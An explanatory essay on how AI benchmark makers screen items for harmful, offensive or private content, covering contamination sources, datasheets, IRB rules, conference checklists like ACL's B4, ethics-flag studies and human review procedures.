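# Screening AI benchmark data for harmful or offensive items

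## What is screened and why public material needs it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a widely used benchmark that is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model answers primary-school maths word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. An item is one unit of a benchmark, which in GSM8K is one word problem with its answer.

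Benchmark makers screen items before release to remove, change or restrict the harmful or offensive ones. Usually this means that somebody reads the items. Offensive content insults, demeans or distresses the people who see it. Harmful content is a broader category that also includes illegal images, dangerous instructions and material that injures the people it depicts.

Benchmark makers need to screen their data because they write only part of it themselves. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of them, reused data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, took items from human exams and other existing sources in 38.2%, and generated items with a language model in 31.2%. The shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks had a single source. When makers reuse data, a harmful or offensive item that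 an earlier maker missed can end up in the new benchmark, and the new maker may well assume that someone has already screened the data.

### How harmful content gets in

Exam papers and exercise books need screening even though they look like the safest source, because teachers and publishers write them for particular classrooms and some of the material is bad. *CMATH* (2023), for instance, takes its Chinese primary-school problems from exercise books and exams that anyone can download. Robelen (2012), in *Math Problems Using Slavery Upset Families in Georgia School*, reported on a third-grade worksheet with a problem about trees that each had 56 oranges: "If 8 slaves pick them equally, then how much would each ..." In another problem, students had to work out how many beatings a man called Frederick got in a week if he got two a day. The school district explained that teachers had been trying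 to work history into mathematics. The arithmetic in both problems is sound, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would have passed them.

Other teaching materials have similar problems. *SafeMath* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of textbooks from several countries that found biased portrayals of professions and domestic roles, and reports of arithmetic exercises that refer to casualties or militant figures. Benchmark makers nonetheless tend to trust exams. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that released multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of these drew directly on human exams and assumed the questions were already good. Quality control covers more than screening, so the share of the 39 papers that reported no screening is at least 23% and probably much higher.

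Encyclopedias are the usual source for questions of fact. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined 30 popular benchmarks and found that 13 started from web sources, with Wikipedia behind most of the encyclopedic ones. Volunteers edit Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and some edits are vandalism. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a vandalism detector for Wikidata, treats reversal by other users as the sign of vandalism and notes that such reversals are rare, but a copy of the database made before vandalism is repaired will preserve it. Accurate articles can also cause problems, because an encyclopedia has to describe massacres and sexual crimes, and a question taken from such an article reaches the reader without the surrounding explanation.

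Strangers on forums swear, quarrel and confide in one another. The documentation for *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* (2022), a set of photo critiques from Reddit, warns that comments may contain sensitive facts that users disclosed about themselves, along with links that could identify them. Code repositories are a less obvious source of harmful or private material. Their code, comments, documentation and sample data can all contain insults, email addresses or working passwords. Repositories also store text that has little to do with programming. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found 21 collections of prompts (instructions for language models) on GitHub before they narrowed their catalogue to 129 from all sources. The prompts people write for chatbots are not always fit to publish.

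Both photographs and the text attached to them can contain harmful or offensive material. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), which presents a dataset of inferences that people drew from pictures, reports six arguably offensive cases in a sample of 30,000, all of them remarks that stigmatised somebody's weight. Some of the dataset's film stills also show gore and Nazi symbols. That collection is fairly clean, and pictures gathered from the open web are much worse. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports an audit of LAION-400M, a set of about 414 million image-caption pairs from random web pages, carried out after users of its search tool kept getting pornographic and violent pictures for seemingly innocent queries. LAION-400M is training material and far larger than any benchmark, but a benchmark maker who samples from the same web pages can pick up the same content.

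### What a screener looks for, and who gets hurt

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) lists three groups at risk from harmful text in research: the people the data represents, the people who work with the data, and the people who read or hear about the results. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Users of AI models are a fourth group, because models can pick up harms from their training data and developers tune models to do well on benchmarks.

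Slurs and stereotypes harm the groups they name, even if no member of those groups ever reads the file. They also reach users through the way models are scored. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited 14 datasets and found questions, most clearly in ArabCulture, whose marked answer ascribed uniform behaviour or values to a whole nation or gender. A model that rejects the generalisation is marked wrong. Such items may be few, since the audit discarded only seven of ArabCulture's 3,482 items for faults of any kind. Kraft and colleagues argue more broadly that biased benchmarks reward developers for building biased models. They measured skew in the benchmarks, such as the larger share of men, but not its effect on any model, so the link to biased models is a reasonable inference rather than a finding. None of the 30 papers they read mentioned any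 measure of toxicity.

Sexual and violent material most affects the people who handle it. A labeller may see hundreds of examples, compared with the one or two that a reader sees in the finished paper, and Kirk and colleagues warn that repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma. The people in the pictures may also never have agreed to have them published.

Dangerous instructions, unlike offensive items, may not upset anyone who reads them. A bomb recipe can be written in neutral, polite language, so a screener who looks only for offensive content will miss it. The people harmed are outsiders, attacked by someone who found the recipe in the benchmark or got it from a model trained on the benchmark.

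Private information harms the person it concerns, and removing the name often doesn't help. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, point out that longer passages of text are almost impossible to anonymise. Anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original post and its author, and writing style and habitual typing errors can identify an anonymous author whose other texts are public. Language models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them. The dataset will also keep the old version of a text even if a person later withdraws a comment or wins an appeal against a court's decision.

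Illegal images, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), differ from other harmful content because possessing them is a crime in most countries, often even for researchers. Kirk and colleagues say that such material probably needs safeguards beyond those in their own guidelines. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had found such images in NudeNet, a collection that researchers used to build nudity detectors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that NudeNet held more than 700,000 images scraped from the internet, that more than 120 of them showed identified or known victims, and that over 250 academic works had cited or used the collection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* records continuing harm to the victims and legal risk for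 the researchers who had downloaded the files. Removing such images after release is a poor remedy. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, which describes a similar discovery, notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or to stop its spread, when no central authority hosts the data.

### Sought and unsought content

Kirk and colleagues classify textual harms by type, by whom they affect, and by whether the researchers were looking for them. The third distinction matters most for what a screener should do. Harmful content is sought when researchers deliberately include it to study it, and unsought when it comes in by accident with material gathered for another purpose.

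A mathematics benchmark collected from online worksheets might unintentionally include the problem in which eight slaves pick 56 oranges. The item tests whether a model can divide 56 by 8, and it would do so equally well with eight farm workers or no people at all. Deleting or rewriting it does not weaken the benchmark, and keeping it insults readers for no gain, so the presumption is in favour of removal. Kirk and colleagues hold the people who create such datasets responsible for auditing them before public release.

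*BAN-PL* (2023), a dataset for testing hate-speech detectors, collects posts that moderators banned from the Polish site Wykop.pl. Its initial harmful class held 379,511 pieces of content, including 75,396 banned for inciting hatred or violence and 72,990 for personal attacks. If a screener removed everything hateful, the dataset could no longer test whether a detector recognizes hate speech. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also needs its offensive content, because its questions are deliberately written around known stereotypes. Some questions give the model too little information to answer, to test whether it falls back on the stereotype, and others give enough, to test whether bias overrides the correct answer. Models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer agreed with the stereotype, a gap that could not have been measured with harmless questions.

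Sought content therefore calls for preparing the people who will read it, limiting how much each person sees, and adding warnings or access limits on release. Kirk and colleagues observe that unsought content poses a different kind of risk. It is less concentrated than sought content, but it catches people unprepared, while those who work with sought content know to expect it.

A benchmark's subject does not show whether its harmful content is deliberate. Basu and colleagues deliberately put harmful content in ToxicGSM, a mathematics dataset of about 1,900 items. They had a language model without safety training rewrite problems from GSM8K around themes such as fraud, violence and bomb making, while keeping the numbers. They wanted to test whether models repeat the harmful story when they solve the problem. Screeners need to know a benchmark's purpose to judge its items, because a sentence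 they should remove from GSM8K is part of the test in ToxicGSM.

Some material fits neither case neatly. *Pile of Law* (2022), a large collection of legal texts, did not seek out racist language but contains some because courts often quote it when they set out the facts of a case. This language was left in, partly because a legal model needs the facts and partly so that others could develop filters sensitive to context. Datasets that deliberately collect harmful content also need screening, because they can contain harmful details that serve no purpose in the dataset, such as a home address revealed in a hateful post.

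### The datasheet question

The current practice of reporting whether a dataset contains harmful or offensive items comes largely from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). In electronics, every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* adapted this idea into a list of questions for the makers of any dataset to answer. One question, under the heading of composition, is whether the dataset contains anything that, "if viewed directly", could offend, insult or threaten people, or otherwise make them anxious. Makers who answer yes should explain why.

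The datasheet's question about data that might be offensive "if viewed directly" covers how a person might feel on seeing the raw item. It does not cover harmful text that is unlikely to upset a reader, such as a dryly written bomb recipe. The datasheet has separate questions about private information, which cover confidential data, sensitive data and whether individuals can be identified. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, and worded them to discourage simple yes-or-no answers. They also said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

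Makers still answer the question in nearly its original wording, but their answers differ. *XLRS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of aerial and satellite pictures, answers no, which is the only one of the three answers here that makes a claim about every item. *UHR-Micro* (2026), in the same field, says it "does not intentionally include" offensive content, which describes its makers' aims but leaves open whether any items are offensive. *MONET* (2026), a collection of web images for training, acknowledges that offensive or distressing content may remain despite filtering. Conference checklists have since made a similar question routine for authors.

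Gebru and colleagues ask separately, under data collection, whether an institutional review board or similar body examined the project, and with what outcome. Ethics review is the examination of a project or paper for ethical problems, such as those involving consent, pay and foreseeable misuse, by an institution's board or a conference's ethics reviewers. These reviewers work from a protocol or manuscript, whereas screening means going through the items. A project can therefore pass ethics review even if one of its questions contains a slur, or fail because its makers copied private messages without permission, even if every item is inoffensive. Many benchmarks never go before a board. *PaperMind* (2026), which built questions from published scientific papers, states that it involved no human-subject research and separately reports reviewing and filtering the question–answer pairs for inappropriate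 content.

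## The rules that ask authors to check, and how they are followed

### Why university ethics boards seldom see a benchmark

American universities send research on people to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The boards follow the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies have adopted. Most benchmarks built from public material never reach a board, and the definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) explain why. (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.)

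The rule applies to research on human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own benchmark. A human subject is a living individual about whom the researcher gathers information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that people could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. A fractions problem from a worksheet isn't about any living individual. A post on an open forum is about somebody, but its author can hardly expect it to stay out of public view. Even when material counts as identifiable private information, the rule exempts research that reuses it if it is publicly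 available.

If a board did review a benchmark, its members would weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits, but the rule directs them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If the benchmark rewarded models for stereotyped answers, the harm to people who later used those models would probably be outside the board's remit.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of data tables that contain text, answered "not applicable" to the checklist question about IRB approval because all its data came from existing public sources and it had no human subjects. That answer is sound under the Common Rule. But researchers can go wrong if they treat "no human subjects" and "exempt" as the same thing. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) explains that research with human subjects must go to the IRB even if it qualifies for an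 exemption, because researchers at an institution bound by the rule cannot declare themselves exempt. This could matter to benchmark makers who study the people answering their questions, for example to see how human scores vary with age or education.

*Ethics of Open Data* (2022) notes that ethics boards' reviews also vary greatly between campuses, and that boards generally do not cover public records, personal blogs or social media where the researcher never interacts with anyone. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, cite a study of staff at 59 American boards that found no consensus on which social-computing projects need review. They also cite a count of 727 studies using Reddit data, of which only 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption.

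In a survey of Twitter users that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, 61.2% did not know that researchers used tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should ask permission first. Public material can also contain things that the people who wrote it never meant anyone to read. Scientists who post papers on the preprint site arXiv usually upload the source files too, with old comments and deleted paragraphs still in them. Pennekamp and colleagues report that an analysis of 600,000 submissions found that 27% of the uploaded data was not needed to produce the papers, and that this surplus included offensive text. They conclude that researchers should treat public availability as the start of their ethical reasoning, whereas the exemption lets them stop there.

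The argument for abolishing the exemption is good on privacy and consent, but weaker for offensive items. IRBs protect research subjects, and a worksheet problem about slaves picking oranges doesn't involve any. Abolishing the exemption would send more scraped forum posts to IRBs, but it would not make anyone responsible for checking exam questions for slurs. That responsibility falls to the authors, and the conferences that publish their papers are the main bodies that ask whether they have checked.

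### The path of a dataset paper through NeurIPS

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest AI conferences. Since 2021 it has run a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, now called Evaluations and Datasets.

Authors who submit a dataset in 2026 must put it online where reviewers can get at it and describe it in a Croissant file, a standard format for dataset descriptions that software can read. The core fields cover matters such as the dataset's name, licence and file structure. NeurIPS (2026), in its hosting guidelines, also requires a minimum set of "responsible AI" fields:

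- the data's limitations
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- the uses for which the makers have shown the data to be valid
- likely social effects, including risks of misuse
- whether any of the data is synthetic
- the datasets from which this one derives
- how the makers collected, filtered and labelled the data

These fields used to be optional, and NeurIPS described their adoption in 2025 as minimal. The track's chairs then made them compulsory, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (2026). Authors who leave them out risk rejection.

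NeurIPS has no required field specifically for harmful or offensive content. Benchmark makers who had removed slurs would report this under collection and filtering, where NeurIPS asks how the data was cleaned and by which people or software. The field for personal or sensitive information lists attributes of people, such as gender, health and religion, so makers could fill it in truthfully without mentioning that their benchmark contains obscene questions.

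Software then reports to the reviewers whether the links work, the hosting platform is valid and the required metadata is present. It cannot tell whether the metadata is true. NeurIPS (2026) therefore tells reviewers in its guidelines to judge for themselves whether the authors have documented the data adequately, and forbids them to use language models for any part of the review. An author who left a field empty or filled it with placeholder text may have the paper rejected at this stage.

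It is less certain how closely reviewers look at the data itself. In a survey NeurIPS ran after announcing its 2025 acceptance decisions, 11% of the reviewers who replied had judged submissions from the papers alone, without inspecting the datasets. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and the real share may well be higher, since conscientious reviewers are probably more likely to answer a survey. The other 89% had opened the data, but a reviewer can do that to check that the files load without reading more than a few items.

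A reviewer can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers only if the work appears to raise an issue under the NeurIPS code of ethics and the reviewer doesn't feel confident enough to assess how serious it is or to suggest a remedy. In one example NeurIPS gives, a paper needs an ethics review because its dataset for testing child-safety guardrails seems to lack suitable gated access (release only to approved users), and the reviewer doesn't know the field's practices well enough to help the authors. In another, a benchmark draws on news articles from sources that do not filter out racial discrimination and misogyny, but the paper doesn't need an ethics review because the reviewer can point out the problem and suggest a fix.

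Whether a paper goes to ethics review thus depends on the reviewer's competence as well as on the content. The news benchmark is a textbook case of harmful content that was collected unintentionally, yet under the guidelines a single technical reviewer, recruited for expertise in machine learning, may settle it during an ordinary review. The conference's figures for ethics flags would then not include it.

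Each ethics reviewer takes up to five flagged papers, and in 2026 most of them worked between 6 and 20 July. They advise on risks and suggest changes. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. It leaves decisions on acceptance to the programme committee, which rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. Authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to release the ethics review, so the public may never learn of it.

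### What the flag rates measure

NeurIPS has published flag counts for several years, though not always in the same detail.

| Year | Flagged, all submissions | Flagged, datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 474 of 10,858 (4.37%) | 112 of 447 (25.06%) |
| 2023 | 502 of 13,321 (3.77%) | 107 of 976 (10.96%) |
| 2024 | 958 of 17,491 (5.48%) | no separate figure |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the ethics chairs' report for 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023), and those for 2024 come from that year's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2024). The 2025 fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377, but doesn't include the number of flagged papers (NeurIPS, 2025).

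The chairs were pleased that the rate in the datasets track fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, and took it as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The numbers allow a duller explanation. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported that ethics reviewers found no apparent issue in 50 of the 81 dataset papers they counted as flagged that year, and that reviewers had complained about not knowing what the flag was for. If reviewers simply learned to raise fewer false alarms, the rate would fall without any change in the datasets. (Their 81 also disagrees with the 112 that the later report gives for the same year. With 81, the 2022 rate would be about 18%, still well above that of 2023.)

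In the remaining 31 papers the ethics reviewers confirmed a problem. They classed two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Luccioni and colleagues list the typical concerns as consent, privacy, anonymity, biometrics, storage and web scraping. They also explain that NeurIPS does not insist on IRB approval because access to such boards varies too much between countries. Their list does not include slurs or obscene questions. Perhaps few datasets contained any, but reviewers may also have missed them, because finding an offensive item requires reading the data and not just the paper, which is enough to question a consent procedure.

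### Question B4 and the EMNLP checklists

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology, ask authors about screening more directly, through the Responsible NLP Research Checklist. It is partly based on the checklist for responsible data use that Rogers, Baldwin and Leins proposed in 2021. The ACL checklist has five lead questions, such as whether the authors used or created any datasets, code or models, and 18 sub-questions. In sub-question B4, authors state whether they discussed the steps they took to check their data for "information that names or uniquely identifies individual people or offensive content", and to protect or anonymise it.

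Question B4 covers data that authors used as well as data they collected, so someone who tests a model on an old benchmark has to answer it too. Its weakness is that it combines personal data and offensive content in a single answer, so an author who removed usernames but never looked for slurs can tick "yes" in good faith. The remedy in its wording, anonymisation, also suits personal data such as a home address better than offensive content, since removing the names from a racist joke doesn't stop it being racist.

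Authors who answer "yes" must cite the section of the paper that discusses the matter, and authors who answer "no" must explain why. "Not applicable" requires no explanation, so it is the easiest of the three answers to give.

In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists that ACL published for all papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, one of its large conferences. They covered 1,809 papers from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion track for accepted papers with a narrower contribution or less thorough evaluation. They used a language model to extract the ticked boxes from an image of each checklist and the written reasons from a text version. They then compared 2,911 extracted entries from 71 papers with the originals and found three errors, so the counts themselves are reliable.

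B4 had the fewest "yes" answers of the six sub-questions about datasets and other research materials, and Jinnath and Zhao report that it also had the highest rate of "not applicable". They suggest that many authors may have data that needs no anonymising, or that many may never have checked. They suspect that authors feel exempt because their datasets are public. If so, those authors are applying the Common Rule's reasoning to a form where it doesn't belong. Public availability may affect whether a name needs protecting, but it doesn't affect whether the data contains offensive content, so "not applicable" is hard to justify for that half of B4 in any paper that uses text written by people.

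Authors often gave short explanations or none. The main track had 2,074 "no" answers that required an explanation. Of these explanations, 721 had ten words or fewer and 213 were blank, together 44.9% by the study's calculation. The figure covers all the sub-questions, not just B4, and word count is a crude measure of quality, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. One of their own examples of a proper explanation, that the authors used the materials under the original licence, is eight words long in the original and would count as brief. A long explanation can also be evasive. The blank explanations, about a tenth of the total, are a clearer sign of a problem than the short ones.

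They also looked for contradictions, in which authors answered "no" to a lead question and then "yes" to one of its sub-questions. For example, an author might deny using any datasets and then claim to have documented them. This happened in 281 main-track checklists (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings checklists. (The paper's abstract gives 6%, which its own counts do not support.) The lead question on datasets and other materials had the most contradictions, in 171 main-track checklists. Most are probably harmless, and the submission software could prevent them by greying out the sub-questions, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend. But the contradictions do suggest that a good many authors fill in the form quickly and don't read it back.

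The "yes" answers may deserve more suspicion than the "no" answers. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the sections authors cited addressed the question, but they came across papers that cited a "Limitations" section for a discussion of risks when the section covered only technical shortcomings. In the worst checklist they found, the author referred more than 40 times to fewer than five sections. A reviewer who wanted to verify the answer to B4 would have to search those sections for a sentence about screening, and few reviewers have the time.

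### Whether an ethics flag changes the research

Authors fill in a checklist themselves, whereas an ethics flag comes from someone else, so one might expect it to have more effect. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

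The researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, read the 601 most likely matches by hand and kept the 446 that were the same project. For each one, they found the original concern and compared the corresponding parts of the two versions.

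Of the 446 cases, 217 showed no change related to the concern. In another 153, the authors mainly changed their wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms or toning down a claim. The remaining 76, or 17%, showed a change in the methods or procedures at issue. Some of these authors removed identifiers from their data, some obtained consent or IRB review, and others restricted access or added safety tests.

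To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three of the 25 authors they had invited. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and new reviewers at the next conference might not raise it again. One interviewee described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

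The 17% is a poor result for a process meant to steer research, but it doesn't exactly measure how often ethics flags succeed. The study leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have fixed the problem during review, and, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also assumes that every flag called for a change. At NeurIPS in 2022, the specialists found nothing wrong in more than half of the flagged dataset papers. If ICLR's reviewers raise false alarms about as often, many of the 217 unchanged papers had nothing to fix. However, the researchers did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so some of the 76 changes might have happened without a flag.

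The flags covered six kinds of ethical concern, from discrimination to research integrity, and the study does not separate out harmful items in datasets. Authors might be more willing to act on flags about harmful items, since deleting 40 bad questions from a finished benchmark takes an afternoon, while an author who failed to get consent from thousands of people may have to start again.

### What published ethics statements disclose

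Outside readers rarely see reviewers' reports or raw checklists, so they depend on what authors write in the paper. To judge whether a benchmark was screened properly, they need to know who examined the items, how many items they examined, what criteria they used, and how many items the makers removed. Published statements vary widely on these points.

*STRABLE* answers the question about ethics approval by stating that the data is public and that the project had no human subjects. This correctly answers the question on the form but doesn't address what the tables contain. A hurried reader could still take it to mean that the data is clean.

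Jinnath and Zhao also released a dataset of the EMNLP papers and the explanations that authors typed into their checklists. In their ethics statement, they discuss privacy and licensing but not offensive content. They explain that readers could work out the authors' names from the papers, but that these names are already public and the dataset holds no sensitive personal information beyond ordinary publication details. The risk of offensive content is small, since academics rarely use offensive language in a conference checklist, but the omission fits the pattern that the two researchers found in other authors' answers to B4.

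*XLRS-Bench* answers the datasheet question with a plain no, which is very plausible for aerial images. The answer is weak evidence of screening, because a team could give it after examining every image or after simply assuming that aerial views are harmless.

*PaperMind* comes closer because it reports a check of the question–answer pairs for inappropriate content. But "inappropriate" is a loose criterion, and a check could mean anything from two people reading every pair to one person skimming a page.

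*The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* is the most informative of the five. It reports six arguably offensive cases in a sample of 30,000, or one in 5,000, which a reader can use to estimate how many remain in the rest of the collection. It also describes what the six had in common, which gives some idea of what its makers counted as offensive.

The length of an ethics statement doesn't indicate its quality. Pennekamp and colleagues compared the statements of three studies, including their own, that had searched arXiv source files for leaked secrets. The statements were 900, 1,098 and 420 words long. The three teams had worked on the same public collection but disagreed about whether to release their search tools and whether it was acceptable to follow links they found in the files. Careful people can reach different decisions, and a statement is useful if it gives readers enough facts to see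 why. A sentence such as "two of the authors read all 2,000 items against the list in the appendix and removed 14" would answer all four questions in fewer than 20 words.

### The case for checklists and the charge of box-ticking

In 2020, the year before it adopted a checklist, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement, in a freer format, of its broader impact on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements for all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the authors opted out, typically by writing that a statement was not applicable. The average statement was 169 words long, close to the 191 words of the example NeurIPS had offered. Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harms. Yet some investigated the ethical issues of their work thoroughly, and three quarters of the papers in pure theory included at least some discussion,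 although NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip it. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that a requirement can prompt reflection, and that authors need better incentives and clearer guidance. NeurIPS replaced the statement with the checklist after authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility.

This is reasonable evidence that a compulsory question makes some people think, but it doesn't show that their datasets improved as a result. None of the studies here compared datasets made with and without a checklist.

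The better argument for checklists is that they leave a record. Others can check an author's "yes" on B4 against the data, and because ACL published the EMNLP answers, two researchers could find out how more than 3,000 sets of authors had dealt with the question. Checklists seem to need to be mandatory to produce this record, since few authors filled in the responsible-AI fields while they were optional. Without a record, even basic facts can be lost, such as what a dataset's makers filtered out. Wu (2024) reviewed datasets from the NeurIPS track, found that their provenance was often unclear, and traced the problem to ambiguous filtering.

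Critics who call the exercise box-ticking can cite the blank explanations, the contradictions and the incentives. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which used a predecessor of the present checklist and found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Good papers may earn more "yes" answers, but authors who hear of the result are likely to conclude that answering "yes" improves their chances. Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question. NeurIPS tries to counter the incentive by telling reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and that they should reward candour about a paper's limitations.

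Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, but most authors probably first see a conference checklist shortly before the deadline, when the data is complete and the paper nearly written. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review before the full paper, and would have authors confidentially disclose previous flags when they resubmit. Both measures would add work for conferences that already handle more than 20,000 submissions a year.

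Changing the questions would take less work. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, which would eliminate blank answers but encourage padding. They also suggest moving B4 into its own part for data ethics. Splitting B4 into separate questions on personal data and offensive content, and asking for figures, would help more. Neither B4 nor the NeurIPS metadata requires authors to report how many items they examined or removed. An author can tick "yes" without opening the file, but would have to do some screening or invent a result to report the number of items removed.

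## How human reviewers judge items, and why they disagree

Benchmark makers can report how many items they examined and removed only if they set up the review to count them. In a thorough review, they tell question writers what not to submit, write criteria for everything else, choose and train reviewers, and collect each reviewer's judgements separately. They then apply a fixed rule for keeping or dropping items, settle the disputed cases, and log what they removed and why.

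### From the call for questions to the log of removals

Makers who commission new questions can keep some harmful items out before anyone writes them. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the company Scale AI issued a call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, which told contributors not to send any related to "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyberweapons, or virology". Because the rule banned whole subjects, contributors could follow it without judging how dangerous a particular fact was. It also excluded harmless questions, such as how a virus spreads between tomato plants. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower ban on content related to weapons of mass destruction, which would not normally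 include tomato viruses.

An exclusion rule works only if contributors obey it. These contributors were competing for prizes of up to $5,000 a question, but they also had to give their names and institutions, which probably deterred reckless submissions. About 13,000 questions passed a difficulty test, meaning that AI models failed to answer them, and went on to human reviewers, who mainly improved questions and selected them for quality. The call's five guidelines don't mention slurs, sexual content or private information. That omission is understandable when professors are writing questions about topology, but it would be a serious gap in a benchmark open to submissions from the general public.

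Reviewers need criteria more specific than "inappropriate" for items that get past the exclusion rule. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used four yes-or-no questions. The benchmark consists of requests for pictures that are harmful because of how someone could use them, such as a forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure. Reviewers judged whether each request had a clear harmful objective or merely mentioned a sensitive topic, whether it was filed under the right type of use and the right area of risk, and whether it was clear and consistent. They gave a short reason for every "no", so the makers could see which criterion an item had failed.

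Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) fixed the criteria for *CuRSE-Bench* in a codebook before they collected anything. They wanted scenes that look ordinary to most people but are offensive in one culture. One prompt describes a man in a bright green cap posing beside his wife and her colleague. In China, the cap mocks him as a man whose wife is cheating on him. The codebook admits a symbol or gesture only if at least two independent sources document its harmful meaning, an image can show it, an outsider would find it unremarkable, and the researchers can link it to a region. The two-source condition stops reviewers from admitting something on a hunch, but it also excludes insults that nobody has documented yet.

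The makers then have to find reviewers who can recognise what the criteria describe. Phan and colleagues required a graduate degree in the relevant field, had reviewers study ten reviewed examples before starting, and let them answer "Unsure". This is sensible preparation for judging whether a chemistry question has one correct answer, but it is less useful for finding offensive content, since a good chemist may not know that 1488 is a neo-Nazi code. One CuRSE-Bench prompt puts that number on a cyclist's jersey, where most people would take it for a race number. Jang and colleagues assigned two student researchers to each of six world regions, and at least one of each pair was a native speaker from the region.

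Reviewers should record their judgements before they talk to one another. Otherwise the most confident person tends to decide the result, and the benchmark's makers can no longer measure how far the reviewers agreed. Zhu and colleagues had five people assess each request separately, with no discussion afterwards. Reviewers can also be influenced by what the makers show them. The FVH-Bench reviewers saw the intended harm category alongside each request. The student researchers for CuRSE-Bench read an explanation of why each symbol was supposed to be harmful before they judged it. They could hardly have assessed an obscure code without one, but their answers show only that they found the explanation convincing, not that they would have spotted the problem without it.

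Benchmark makers need a procedure for items that still divide the reviewers. For FVH-Bench, the vote was final. Jang and colleagues sent disagreements to adjudication and removed symbols whose meaning was seriously disputed within the region, including reclaimed slurs and contested political emblems. They kept government-censored expressions that deny atrocities or incite hostility against a group, but dropped those that criticise the government. Adjudication left some cases unsettled, such as images of folk saints like Santa Muerte. Their benchmark includes these images under crime-related headings, but many law-abiding people in Latin America venerate the saints, and Jang and colleagues call the classification provisional.

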